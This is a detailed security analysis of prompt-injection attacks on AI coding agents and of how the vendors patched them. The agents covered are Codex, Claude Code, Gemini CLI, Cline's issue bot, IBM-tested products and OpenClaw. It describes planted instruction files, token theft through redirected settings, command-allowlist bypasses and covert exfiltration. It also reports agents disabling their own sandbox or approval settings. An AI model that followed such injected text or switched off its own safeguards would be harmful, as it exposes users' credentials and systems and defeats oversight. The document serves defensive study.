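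This route is plausible, but there is no evidence that the file arrived this way. Marc David also reports that the file launched the installation with a tool found only on Macs, even though the malware campaign behind function-color targets Windows, so it is unclear how much harm the package would have done if Forever had not blocked it.

Forever ran the original file against Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes a 13 KB document that reads like dull engineering guidelines. Codex refuses a short request to install the package, but it followed the instructions in the long document. Whatever task the user gave it, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would also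 run the attacker's command. Forever reports that this worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once.

The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool, and wrote their own file for it. The file asked the agent to save a small settings change, supposedly for a company's internal gateway, that sent the agent's requests to the researchers' server. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* identifies the setting as ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, the same variable that Check Point had used to steal an API key. This time the researchers persuaded the agent to write the variable into the settings itself, instead of having the repository's author set it. Each request then carried the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. Forever puts the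 success rate at about 50%. In about a fifth of tests the researchers could also run code on the machine within the same session.

Press accounts differ on what the 50% refers to. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) uses it for the rate at which Claude Code processed remote code, but Help Net Security and Marc David apply it to the redirected traffic and the leaked token. The second reading fits better with the separate, lower figure for running code in the same session.

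The two main percentages don't show that Codex is nearly twice as easy to attack as Claude Code, because the tests used files with different instructions, one written by a real attacker and the other by the researchers. Help Net Security also doesn't give the number of attempts, which affects how precise the percentages are. Five successes in ten attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for the true rate, while fifty in a hundred would narrow it to about 40% to 60%.

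Forever has a commercial interest in making the danger look common, so its figures on exposure need particular care. The Forever Security post reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. Its summary for managers says instead that half of the companies it measured had employees who ran these assistants at all. A large company might count toward the first figure because a single employee once started an agent in Downloads. Clubic reports that Forever counted more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code from that folder, which at least suggests that people do this regularly.

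There is separate evidence that criminals plant files for coding tools. Google Cloud describes a settings file, distributed in a folder named "coding-challenge", that downloaded and ran code when someone opened the project. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security company, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a group it was already tracking.

### Could the makers do more?

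Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing what its makers intended. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a related attack, in which the company's security team used a malicious software library to write an AGENTS.md file while Codex was preparing a project. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and omit the delay from the summary of changes. In response, OpenAI concluded only that the attack did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses.

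That seems right for NVIDIA's case, where the attacker could already run code inside the project. It doesn't apply to the Downloads folder, where an attacker who at first can only save a text file ends up running programs.

Anthropic has relied on the trust dialog in response to other findings by Forever. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever's reports about files that could read the rest of a user's disk, because the user had agreed to trust the project. Weizman answered that an agent is unusable in a folder it doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic has not been entirely consistent, since it accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's.

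The trust dialog is especially weak for the Downloads folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Websites can still add files to it, so the user's earlier approval also covers instructions added later. A harness could ask again whenever a new instruction file appears, or never treat Downloads as trusted.

It could also stop the agent from editing its own settings, which both of Forever's attacks required. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are, as a mandatory control. None of this would prevent prompt injection, but the makers can clearly do more than Forever suggests. Until they do, Forever's own advice is sensible and free to follow. It recommends not starting an agent in Downloads,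 and reading any instruction file you didn't write before an agent does.

### Security tools attacked by what they scan

A code reviewer has to read whatever an attacker may have written. So does a penetration-testing agent, which attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

Researchers first saw prompt injection as an opportunity for defenders. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) placed instructions in the greeting that a server sends to anyone who scans it, so that a hostile AI agent would read them early in its attack. It also compares these agents to unskilled human hackers, because both readily run untrusted code. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) likewise proposes prompt injection as a defence against attacks run by language models.

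Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed the same thing happening to the tester. They attacked the Cybersecurity AI framework (CAI), a set of agents that look for and exploit vulnerabilities. When CAI examined a malicious web server, the server's replies could take over the agent and potentially give the attacker access to the tester's own system. They also describe several layers of defence they built against this attack.

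Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning compare prompt injection to cross-site scripting, in which text an attacker has left on a website runs as code in other visitors' browsers. They expect prompt injection to need years of dedicated work, as cross-site scripting did before web developers got it under control. The comparison may be a little hopeful, for the same reason David C gave about SQL injection.

### Does defensive AI weaken security?

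The AI Now Institute draws a much broader conclusion from its experiment. Its policy summary advises against using AI agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, because the institute believes that nobody can fix these flaws in the models themselves. The researchers object in particular to a US executive order of June 2026 and to company programmes that promote AI for finding and repairing flaws.

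The experiment supports this conclusion for one common arrangement, in which a company sends every update of its outside libraries to an agent for a security check. If an attacker slips the planted files into one update, the agent runs the hidden program at once, on a machine that may hold the company's credentials. Nothing in the library calls that program, so it might never have run without the check.

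Whether defensive AI weakens security overall also depends on how many flaws it finds, which the researchers did not measure. Some evidence suggests it helps. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, researchers from a small Indian firm, Hacktron, used Claude to break into OpenAI and expose its weaknesses. ITPro reports OpenAI's claim that its new security model found thousands of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. OpenAI is selling that model, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Still, banning agents from cyber defence would prevent these discoveries as well as remove the risk.

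One premise of the AI Now argument also looks weaker now. Milanov and Khlaaf described AI's usefulness to attackers as "yet-to-be-substantiated", but later that month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected them with AI models of its own. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, quotes experts who faulted OpenAI and Anthropic for sloppy safeguards, though two of them still saw a place for AI in defence. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, called for wider access to AI-powered cyber defence. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, said the US military should use advanced models to protect its systems while recognising that they bring a new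 category of risk.

Criminals' agents can fall for planted text too, so the older research on attacking agents further complicates the balance between attackers and defenders. But the defender probably has more to lose, because an attacker can run an agent on a rented machine with nothing valuable on it, while a company's reviewing agent often runs on a machine that holds its source code and keys.

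Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that training cannot remove the weakness, but he does not think this makes AI unsuitable for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a setup in which one process reads untrusted data, can run commands and has access to a sensitive environment, with only a classifier to guard it. An operator can keep these three things apart, for example by having an agent that cannot run anything read the code, and testing the code on a machine that holds no secrets.

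The AI Now researchers doubt that this is enough, because sandboxes have flaws of their own, as Claude Code's did. An agent may also be able to turn its sandbox off. Help Net Security describes one of Forever's tests in which the agent in the coding tool Cursor did this after the sandbox blocked a command, although the attacker's page contained no instruction to do so. These are good reasons to put the barrier outside the agent's control, but weaker reasons to go without one, because an attacker would need a second flaw to escape a well-built sandbox, and Friendly Fire did not include one.

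The researchers also advise against letting an agent read untrusted data if anyone will use its output for security decisions. That would rule out almost any security review, even by a model that cannot run commands. Such a model could miss an attack, as Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did when the researchers asked them about geopy. But the result would be a wrong report, which another tool or a person might still correct before anyone ran the code.

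## GitHub issues that took control of coding agents

The attacks in Friendly Fire began when a developer downloaded a project and ran an agent on it. An agent in a build pipeline instead starts automatically when a certain event occurs. On GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, one such event is the posting of a new issue (a bug report or request on the project's public page).

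Anyone with a free GitHub account can open an issue. Popular projects get more issues than their maintainers can read, and some now have an agent sort new ones, look for duplicates and write a first reply. GitHub's pipeline service, GitHub Actions, starts a temporary machine called a runner, which follows a list of steps called a workflow. One step starts the agent, which reads the issue. The agent needs a key to use the model and a token to reply on GitHub, so the runner usually holds at least those two credentials. Other workflows in the same project may hold the credentials for publishing software.

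Nobody is at the runner to approve commands, so the agent's maker or the project's maintainers have to decide in advance what the agent may do. If a prompt injection in a stranger's issue works, the model will output a command that the stranger chose. The damage then depends on ordinary software: how the harness checks commands, when the sandbox starts, and where the credentials are.

Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked these parts. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, he presented attacks on the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each running in its maker's own GitHub repository with default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the companies therefore could not blame users for a bad configuration. The fullest public account is a set of notes on the talk, *Elad Meged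 (Novee Security)*. Official advisories confirm the Gemini findings and the last of three findings against Claude Code, while the other details rest on Meged's account.

### Claude Code: three patches in three months

Anthropic offers a ready-made version of Claude Code for GitHub Actions. In one of its modes, mentioning @claude in an issue starts the agent with tools that Anthropic approved in advance, including file editing and a few Git commands. Anthropic knew that an attacker might hide a second command inside an approved one, so the harness ran 23 checks on each command, many of them for punctuation used to join or nest commands.

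Meged read Git's manual instead and found that one of the Git commands Claude was allowed to run has an option that names a program for Git to start. The option passed the checks because it contained no suspicious punctuation, and Git started the program. An issue that got Claude to use the option could run anything on the runner and send out the GitHub token, the Anthropic key and every other secret in the workflow.

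Anthropic removed that command and most of the others. Claude Code still ran more than 40 commands without asking because they were considered read-only. It confined the commands on a second, shorter list to the project folder, but that list omitted at least one command that prints a file's contents, so Meged could use it to read any file on the runner. According to the notes on his talk, Anthropic replied that this fell outside its threat model (the attacks it tries to prevent) and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data.

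Meged found a way to expose a pipeline's secrets. Pipelines usually keep secrets in environment variables, and Linux presents a running program's variables as a file. Anthropic's software had a reporting option that copied the results of tool calls into GitHub's summary of the run, so once Claude had read that file, the secrets appeared in the summary. Anthropic blocked this way of exposing them, but Claude could still read the file.

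For his last attack, Meged used Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool asks permission before visiting an unfamiliar site, but it exempted about 98 hosts so that agents could look up documentation. One of these was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and each model's page shows its download count. Meged created 64 model repositories, one for each character that a secret might contain. The injected instructions had the agent fetch the repository for each character of the secret in turn, and Meged could work out the secret by watching which download count went up each time.

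As with the list of permitted sites in EchoLeak, outsiders could use part of an approved site to receive data.

MITRE's entry for CVE-2026-54316 covers only this last flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163. According to the entry, any limits the operator had placed on the agent's tools did not apply to the approved host, so a cautious configuration would not have helped. The severity score is 6.0 ("Medium") because an attacker could read data but not alter anything. The score is also based on an attack in which a user plays some small part, which fits a developer at a laptop better than an unattended pipeline.

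Wiz, a cloud security company, dates Anthropic's advisory to 13 June 2026 and says Anthropic released the patch promptly, but Meged's three findings led to three patches over about three months. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Anthropic assigned the CVE number only at the end of that period. An operator who looked up that number would learn about a moderate data leak and could easily miss the earlier flaw, which let an attacker run any command.

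### Gemini CLI: a command that ran before the sandbox

Google uses Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, to sort new issues in the tool's own repository. Google's April 2026 advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two flaws under a single severity score of 10.0. Only one of them required an attacker to deceive the model.

The flaw that bypassed the model came from how Gemini CLI decided which folders to trust. On a developer's laptop, it loads a project's settings only if the user has chosen to trust the folder. In a pipeline there was no user to ask, so it trusted every folder. If a project used the agent to review pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose, the folder contained the outsider's files. These could include a settings file with hostile environment variables. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows*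 (2026) places the fault in the part of Gemini CLI that launches the sandbox, which failed to make the file's contents safe before they reached a system command. The attacker's command ran directly on the runner "before the agent's sandbox even initialized," according to Novee's report, quoted by The Hacker News (2026). A better model would not have prevented this attack or Check Point's attacks on Claude Code.

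The other flaw did involve the model. Gemini CLI has a mode called "yolo" that approves every tool call, which is useful when no human is present to do so. Google recommended that workflows handling public issues combine it with a strict list of permitted commands. But in yolo mode Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list, so a project that permitted a single harmless command, such as one that prints text, had in effect permitted every command. Maintainers who had followed Google's advice had no way of noticing.

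An attacker who could run commands still had to reach the credentials. Google's workflow kept them in one process and started the agent in another, with the credentials removed from its environment variables. However, both processes ran on the same machine without a barrier between them, and Linux let the agent's process read the first process's variables.

Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security also reported a way to attack through public issues, and Google credits him alongside Meged. In *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026), he writes that an issue could lead to full control of the gemini-cli repository, which has more than 101,000 stars on GitHub. According to SecurityWeek, the agent would send secrets from the build environment to the attacker's server, and the attacker would use them to get a token that can change the repository's code. Everyone who later installed Gemini CLI would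 receive the attacker's changes.

CVE-2026-12537 came two months after the advisory and covers less. It describes the settings file and the sandbox launcher but not the ignored command list, and it does not credit Lisichkin. Someone who read only that entry might wrongly conclude that a pipeline was safe as long as it handled issues and no pull requests.

Its severity score depends on which version of CVSS is used. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists 10.0 under the newest version and 7.8 under the older one in *CVE-2026-12537* (2026). The older formula gives 7.8 if, for example, the scorer treats a hostile file as a local attack that needs somebody to open it. A score of 10.0 seems closer to the truth for a public repository whose pipeline automatically opens every stranger's file. CISA recorded no exploitation of this flaw or of CVE-2026-54316, but it made both assessments on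 the day of publication.

Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. Gemini CLI now applies the command list in yolo mode and no longer loads settings in a pipeline until the operator has marked the folder as trusted. Witts calls this a redesign of the agent's "entire trust model", though the advisory describes only these two changes. Google warns that they may cause some existing workflows to stop working without an error message. The operator can mark a folder as trusted by setting one environment variable, but doing so just to get a broken pipeline running again, without reading Google's guidance on untrusted input, brings back the old exposure.

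Lisichkin published another attack on the same project in August. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how the attack started with a GitHub issue and reached one of Google's internal cloud projects. Hidden instructions in the issue gave access to temporary cloud credentials, one of which allowed its holder to impersonate a more powerful account. The attack did not require the pipeline to store a valuable password, because the pipeline could request credentials.

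### Codex: instructions left for the next agent

OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues looked more careful than the other two. It ran Codex twice. In the first run, Codex read and classified the stranger's issue under strict instructions and without a GitHub token. An ordinary program then checked that the classification was valid. Codex ran again only after this check, this time with a token, to label the issue.

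Both runs used the same copy of the repository, though. An attacker could write an issue that got Codex to save an AGENTS.md file there during the first run. The classification was normal and passed the check. When Codex started again, this time with access to the token, it loaded AGENTS.md as project instructions and followed the attacker's text. The notes on Meged's talk describe the first agent as having no tools, but it could evidently write to the shared copy.

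OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files it protects. It considered NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack less serious, but in this one the file let an outsider's text pass from the agent that read it to one with more authority. According to Underhill, other organisations that pass a shared folder from one agent to the next may still be vulnerable, and updating Codex won't necessarily protect them because OpenAI made much of the repair in its own workflow.

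### Cline: from an ignored report to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with five million installations, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. They chose settings that let anyone with a GitHub account trigger it and let Claude run any command. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, calls this equivalent to giving every GitHub user a command line on the runner.

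The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the workflow within days. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes testing it on a copy of the repository. He opened an issue whose title resembled an error message and asked for a helper package to be installed. Claude installed it in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. Installing such a package runs a script that comes with it, so Claude had no chance to inspect the attacker's code first.

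By itself, this would have given an attacker fairly little. The workflow's GitHub token allowed reading the code and writing to issues but not changing the code, and the only other secret was the key to Anthropic's model. The tokens for publishing Cline were in a separate workflow that released a test version every night.

The two workflows shared a cache, a store of downloaded components that saves time on later builds. GitHub doesn't let anyone overwrite a cache entry, but since November 2025 it has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as the total exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine components, then store altered ones under the same names. The nightly workflow would load these and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens also worked for Cline's ordinary releases, because the registries tie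 a token to a publisher or a package and don't distinguish test versions from ordinary ones. The maintainers had sensibly limited the agent's GitHub permissions, but an attacker who controlled the agent could use the shared cache to get around those limits.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried three more times, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, and received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

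The next day an anonymous correspondent wrote to Khan, claiming to have working credentials for two of the registries that distribute Cline. Khan passed this on. Cline answered on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token, but it had deleted the wrong one for npm, where it distributes its command-line version. Staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Early on 17 February an unknown person used the exposed token to publish cline@2.3.0.

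The release differed from the previous version only in that its installation script also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source personal agent. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated builds download packages too. Cline's code editor extensions, which it distributes separately, were unaffected.

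Rizwan describes the added software, OpenClaw, as benign, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious. Rizwan is right that OpenClaw is not malware, but it normally runs with all its user's permissions, and these users had not asked for it. Whoever held the token could just as easily have published a program that stole passwords.

The evidence is not equally good for every step from Khan's finding to this release.

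| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue could make the agent run commands | Khan reproduced it on a copy, and Rizwan confirms the cause | Firm |
| Someone tampered with Cline's cache | Between 31 January and 3 February, nightly releases failed in a way that Khan recognised from Cacheract, his own public tool for such attacks | Likely |
| That person got in through an issue | Khan calls it the most obvious path, but nobody has published the issue | Plausible |
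| An exposed npm token published cline@2.3.0 | Rizwan confirms it | Firm |
| The same person stole the token and used it | Khan presumes so | Unproven |

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the actor "reportedly" exploited the issue workflow. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says more definitely that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. That timing is unlikely because Cline removed the workflow on the day of the disclosure. Anyone who learned of the flaw from Khan's post had half an hour to use it, and then needed a nightly release that still loaded the cache. The thief most likely took the token before 9 February and waited to use it.

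If so, Cline gave the thief the opportunity by leaving Khan's report unread for 39 days, and Khan's post did not cause the theft. Earlier research may have helped the thief, since Cacheract was public and the company Aikido Security had already described the same misconfiguration in other projects.

Cline has stopped using AI to sort issues and no longer uses caches in workflows that publish software. It has also replaced its permanent npm tokens with short-lived credentials that GitHub generates for a single run. When staff revoke a credential, they now have to test that it no longer works.

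### IBM's tests of two commercial agents

Two tests by IBM Research suggest that larger companies with formal security reviews do not necessarily do better than Cline, a young company whose code is public. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, in which the researchers attacked two unnamed proprietary products with permission in 2025.

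One assistant diagnoses GitHub issues and proposes fixes. It starts when a project's owner puts a special tag on an issue. The testers received the assistant's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy running in the cloud. They used this access to save time, and they believe a determined outsider could have inferred much of the same information from the assistant's public replies. The assistant posted detailed feedback even when a prompt injection failed, so an attacker could practise in a private project before attacking a valuable one.

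The testers wrote fake error reports that did not match the project's code. The assistant often relied on the report rather than the code, and the testers could instruct it to edit its own copy of the code until it matched the report. The assistant then recommended a fix for a nonexistent problem, and an attacker could use that fix to introduce a real problem. The original repository stayed unchanged until a person accepted the proposed fix.

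They also got the assistant to run commands of their choice on the machine that hosted it. They used this to connect the machine to a server outside the company, which gave them a command line on the machine. The machine had access to cloud storage with copies of other customers' subscribed repositories, so a hostile issue in one project could expose code from many others.

The other product let customers build their own chatbots and give them tools. It was designed to let customers run Python code on the platform, so the testers checked what that code could reach. They found that outgoing connections were unrestricted, and they also found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some files persisted between sessions, which risked exposing one customer's data to another. When the testers asked for code that would connect to their own server, the model produced a warning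 that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The testers could also have run such code without the model, through a debugging screen that ran customers' code directly.

Afterwards the testers asked the developers what they had relied on for security. The GitHub assistant's team answered that anyone who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." But the owner may not see all the text the agent receives. GitHub displays an issue as a formatted page, while the assistant received the unformatted text. The testers hid instructions in that text that appeared on the page as blank space, so the owner saw only a harmless bug report when approving it.

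The developers had also trusted their existing cloud infrastructure, which already hosted other applications and monitored for unusual activity. The monitoring treated the agent as a trusted internal service and raised no alarm when the agent's commands came from an outsider. The agent's record of what it had read and decided was often missing, which would have made an attack hard to reconstruct.

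Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are, and Eykholt and colleagues don't say how the companies fixed them. The tests do show that professional developers made the same mistakes, despite working under stricter review than most open-source projects.

### Why a list of permitted commands fails

The GitHub assistant's last defence was a list of commands it was allowed to run. Its developers started with the commands the agent often used in benchmark tests, left out dangerous ones such as deletion, banned risky options for the rest, and blocked the symbols that redirect a command's output.

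The testers got past the software's command checks with two ordinary tools, one for finding files and one for editing text, which both have little-known features that start other programs. The developers had banned one such option in the search tool but overlooked another that does nearly the same thing. Eykholt and colleagues also found that once a command matched the permitted list, the software skipped the check against the forbidden list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

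Skipping the check was a bug that a programmer could fix in an afternoon. The hidden features are a harder problem, because a command's name is a poor guide to what it can do. The people who wrote these tools decades ago expected users to already control the machine, so they had no reason to stop a search tool from starting another program. Someone who writes a list of safe commands has to know every option of every tool on it, including options added in later versions, because an attacker needs only one that the writer missed. Anthropic's 23 checks failed this way when Meged used an option of an approved Git command, about a year after IBM's tests.

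Giving the agent no command line is safer. A workflow that sorts issues could give the model a single function that adds one of five labels to the current issue. The model would choose the label, and ordinary code would supply everything else. Khan recommended a similar approach for Cline, limiting Claude to reading files and a few necessary GitHub operations.

An agent that fixes bugs needs to run programs. For such cases, Eykholt and colleagues recommend restrictions enforced by the operating system and the network, such as a sandbox that can connect only to approved addresses. These restrictions apply to everything a program tries to do, whichever command started it. The approved addresses need the same scrutiny as the commands, since Meged got secrets out through an approved website just by fetching pages. He could do this only because the secrets were on the machine where the agent read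 the issue.

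## OpenClaw: a personal agent with its owner's full permissions

The unauthorised Cline release of February 2026 installed OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control by text message. The owner can, for example, text it from a phone to ask it to answer an email, and OpenClaw does this on the owner's computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw. It was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and some advisories still use those names.

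Eykholt and colleagues, the IBM team that tested the two commercial agents, also studied OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. They consider it typical of current agents, partly because companies often borrow from popular open-source projects when they build their own.

### The gateway and its defences

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs on the owner's machine and connects to services such as WhatsApp, iMessage, Telegram and Discord. When a message arrives, the gateway sends it to a language model, along with the chat history, the agent's skills and a list of permitted tools. OpenClaw then carries out any tool calls the model makes until the task succeeds or fails.

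The agent's tools can run shell commands, edit files and control a web browser. The owner can also pair other devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes, so the agent can use a phone's camera or run commands on a second computer. In the February code, OpenClaw typically had all the permissions of its owner's account. The main session, which by default receives every direct message, ran outside any sandbox.

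The project did have defences, mostly against strangers. According to its security guide, an unknown person who messaged the assistant got a pairing code, and OpenClaw ignored the message until the owner approved the sender. In group chats, a list determined who could give the assistant instructions. Owners could also run tools in a container, a type of sandbox that gives a program its own restricted view of the machine. The project scanned skills for malware, since a malicious skill could steer the agent too.

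Eykholt and colleagues thought these rules were hard to use correctly. An owner could set them for the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated rules determined which setting took precedence. OpenClaw has a command that checks for dangerous settings, but no check can detect that a valid setting is not what the owner meant.

The defences also assume a single owner or a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can read the transcripts of every other session on the gateway, including other people's.

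OpenClaw has loosened one default since IBM's study. In February it asked the owner before running dangerous commands. According to the release notes for *openclaw 2026.4.2*, commands on the owner's machine now run without a prompt unless the owner changes the setting. The project says it chose this default for owners who trust their assistant. In September 2026, OpenClaw's documentation, *The trust boundary*, still described sandboxing as off by default.

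A later OpenClaw release, *v2026.8.1*, made tighter limits easier to set by letting the owner choose read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session. Existing sessions without a chosen mode keep their old permissions after the update.

### CVE-2026-25253: a stolen token after one click

The owner manages the gateway through a web page called the Control UI. The page stores a token that proves to the gateway that its commands come from the owner. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how an attacker could steal this token and use it to run commands on the owner's machine. depthfirst sells an AI tool that looks for flaws in code, and the tool noticed that three steps in the page were dangerous together:

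1. The Control UI accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, and saved that address.
2. It connected to the address as soon as it loaded.
3. It sent the stored token as part of the connection.

An attacker could therefore write a link that set the gateway to the attacker's server. When the owner clicked it, the browser sent the token to that server. Claude Code had leaked API keys in much the same way.

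With the token, the attacker could log in to that owner's gateway if it was open to the internet. But most owners ran the gateway on loopback, a network address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Mav Levin, a researcher at depthfirst, got around this by reaching the gateway through the owner's browser.

Browsers normally stop a page on one website from freely exchanging data with another site or with a program on the user's machine. They do not apply this rule to WebSockets, a type of connection that stays open so both sides can send messages. The server receiving the connection has to check which website opened it. OpenClaw's gateway did not, so a script on Levin's page, running in the owner's browser, could connect to the local gateway and present the stolen token.

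Levin still had to get past the approval prompts and, if the owner used one, the container. The token gave him the authority to change both settings, so he did not need a flaw in either. His script turned off the prompts, set OpenClaw to run commands directly on the machine, and then ran a harmless command as proof. This all happened within milliseconds of the owner opening the page.

The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), confirms the attack and gives it a severity score of 8.8. Anyone who had logged in to the Control UI was vulnerable, including owners whose gateway listened only on loopback. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that the fixed version, 2026.1.29, came out on 30 January, two days before depthfirst published. The owner must now confirm a new gateway address before the Control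 UI connects to it.

This confirmation prevents the theft unless the owner approves the attacker's address. The published descriptions of the patch do not mention limiting what the token can do, so a thief who got it another way could presumably still have turned off the safety settings. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), from March, describes another way the token was exposed. OpenClaw's Mac app had been putting the gateway's token and password into the web address of the Control UI, and the page then saved the token in browser storage that scripts could read.

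CISA's 3 February assessment in the CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), lists a proof of concept but no attacks. CISA made the assessment only two days after depthfirst published its method.

### AutoJack and other attacks on local services

In June 2026, Microsoft described a related attack, AutoJack, in which a web page that an agent visited could reach a service on the agent's machine. As with Levin's attack, keeping the service off the internet did not protect it, because a program on the same machine had loaded the attacker's page.

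Levin's attack required the owner to open his page. In AutoJack the agent opens the page itself, so the attacker may only need to publish one that the agent is likely to visit. Owners can learn to be careful with links, but an agent researching a question may open dozens of pages they never see.

OpenClaw has had to fix a similar flaw between its agent and local services. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (July 2026) describes how the model could supply a local address, and OpenClaw would send a message there along with the gateway's credentials. The attacker would presumably also have needed a way to receive the credentials at that address, which makes this flaw harder to exploit than Levin's.

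The project had already tightened its browser controls in April. The notes for *openclaw 2026.4.10* list stricter limits on the addresses the agent's browser may open, including when a click redirects it. The security guide also lists allowing the browser to reach private networks as a dangerous setting. These are sensible defences against an attack like AutoJack, since an agent rarely needs to let a public web page communicate with programs on its own machine.

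### Gateways open to the internet

In the last week of January 2026, the number of OpenClaw instances rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000, according to CyberInsider's *Critical 1-click RCE bug in OpenClaw enables full system takeover*. These figures probably count only the gateways that answered an internet scan, which cannot detect gateways that listen only on loopback. At about the same time, depthfirst put the number of developers using OpenClaw at over 100,000.

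Even on that reading, the figure of 21,000 counts gateways that answered a scan, not machines that attackers could take over. An attacker can control a gateway only if its password is missing or weak, they have a stolen token, or a flaw lets them in without a password or token. Finding an exposed gateway was not enough to exploit CVE-2026-25253, because the owner first had to open a hostile link. But the flaw also worked against gateways on loopback, which no scan would have counted. The number of exploitable gateways could therefore be much higher or lower than the number of reachable ones.

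An owner can expose a gateway by accident. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that an ordinary installation listens on loopback, but the ready-made container images accept connections from other machines by default. A container that limits what an agent can do to its host may therefore also make the gateway easier to reach. According to later documentation, the gateway will not listen beyond loopback without a working login method. A gateway with this protection may still appear in a scan, but a stranger cannot give it commands without a credential.

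### Can an agent protect its settings from itself?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that OpenClaw has a weakness that bug fixes won't remove. The agent can read and change any file its owner can, including its own settings and code. An attacker who gets a prompt injection past the model could make the agent switch off its defences one by one. If the owner's account can run administrator commands without a password, the agent could change user passwords and give the attacker lasting control of the machine.

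The researchers call this an "intrinsic byproduct of the agent's power to act as the user". They present the attack as theoretical and did not demonstrate it.

OpenClaw's advisories soon confirmed part of the danger. OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026) describes how an agent could change a setting to turn off command approval without the owner's consent. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.28. The agent also has a tool for editing the gateway's settings, and the maintainers kept a list of sensitive settings that the tool could not change. According to GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), until version 2026.4.20 that list left out the sandbox rules, the gateway's login settings and the list of MCP servers, among others.

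The maintainers abandoned that approach in version 2026.4.23. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the list had not kept up with new settings. The tool now lets the agent change only a few settings, such as its prompts and choice of model. A list of permitted settings should work better than the lists of permitted commands that failed in other agents, because a setting usually has one known effect.

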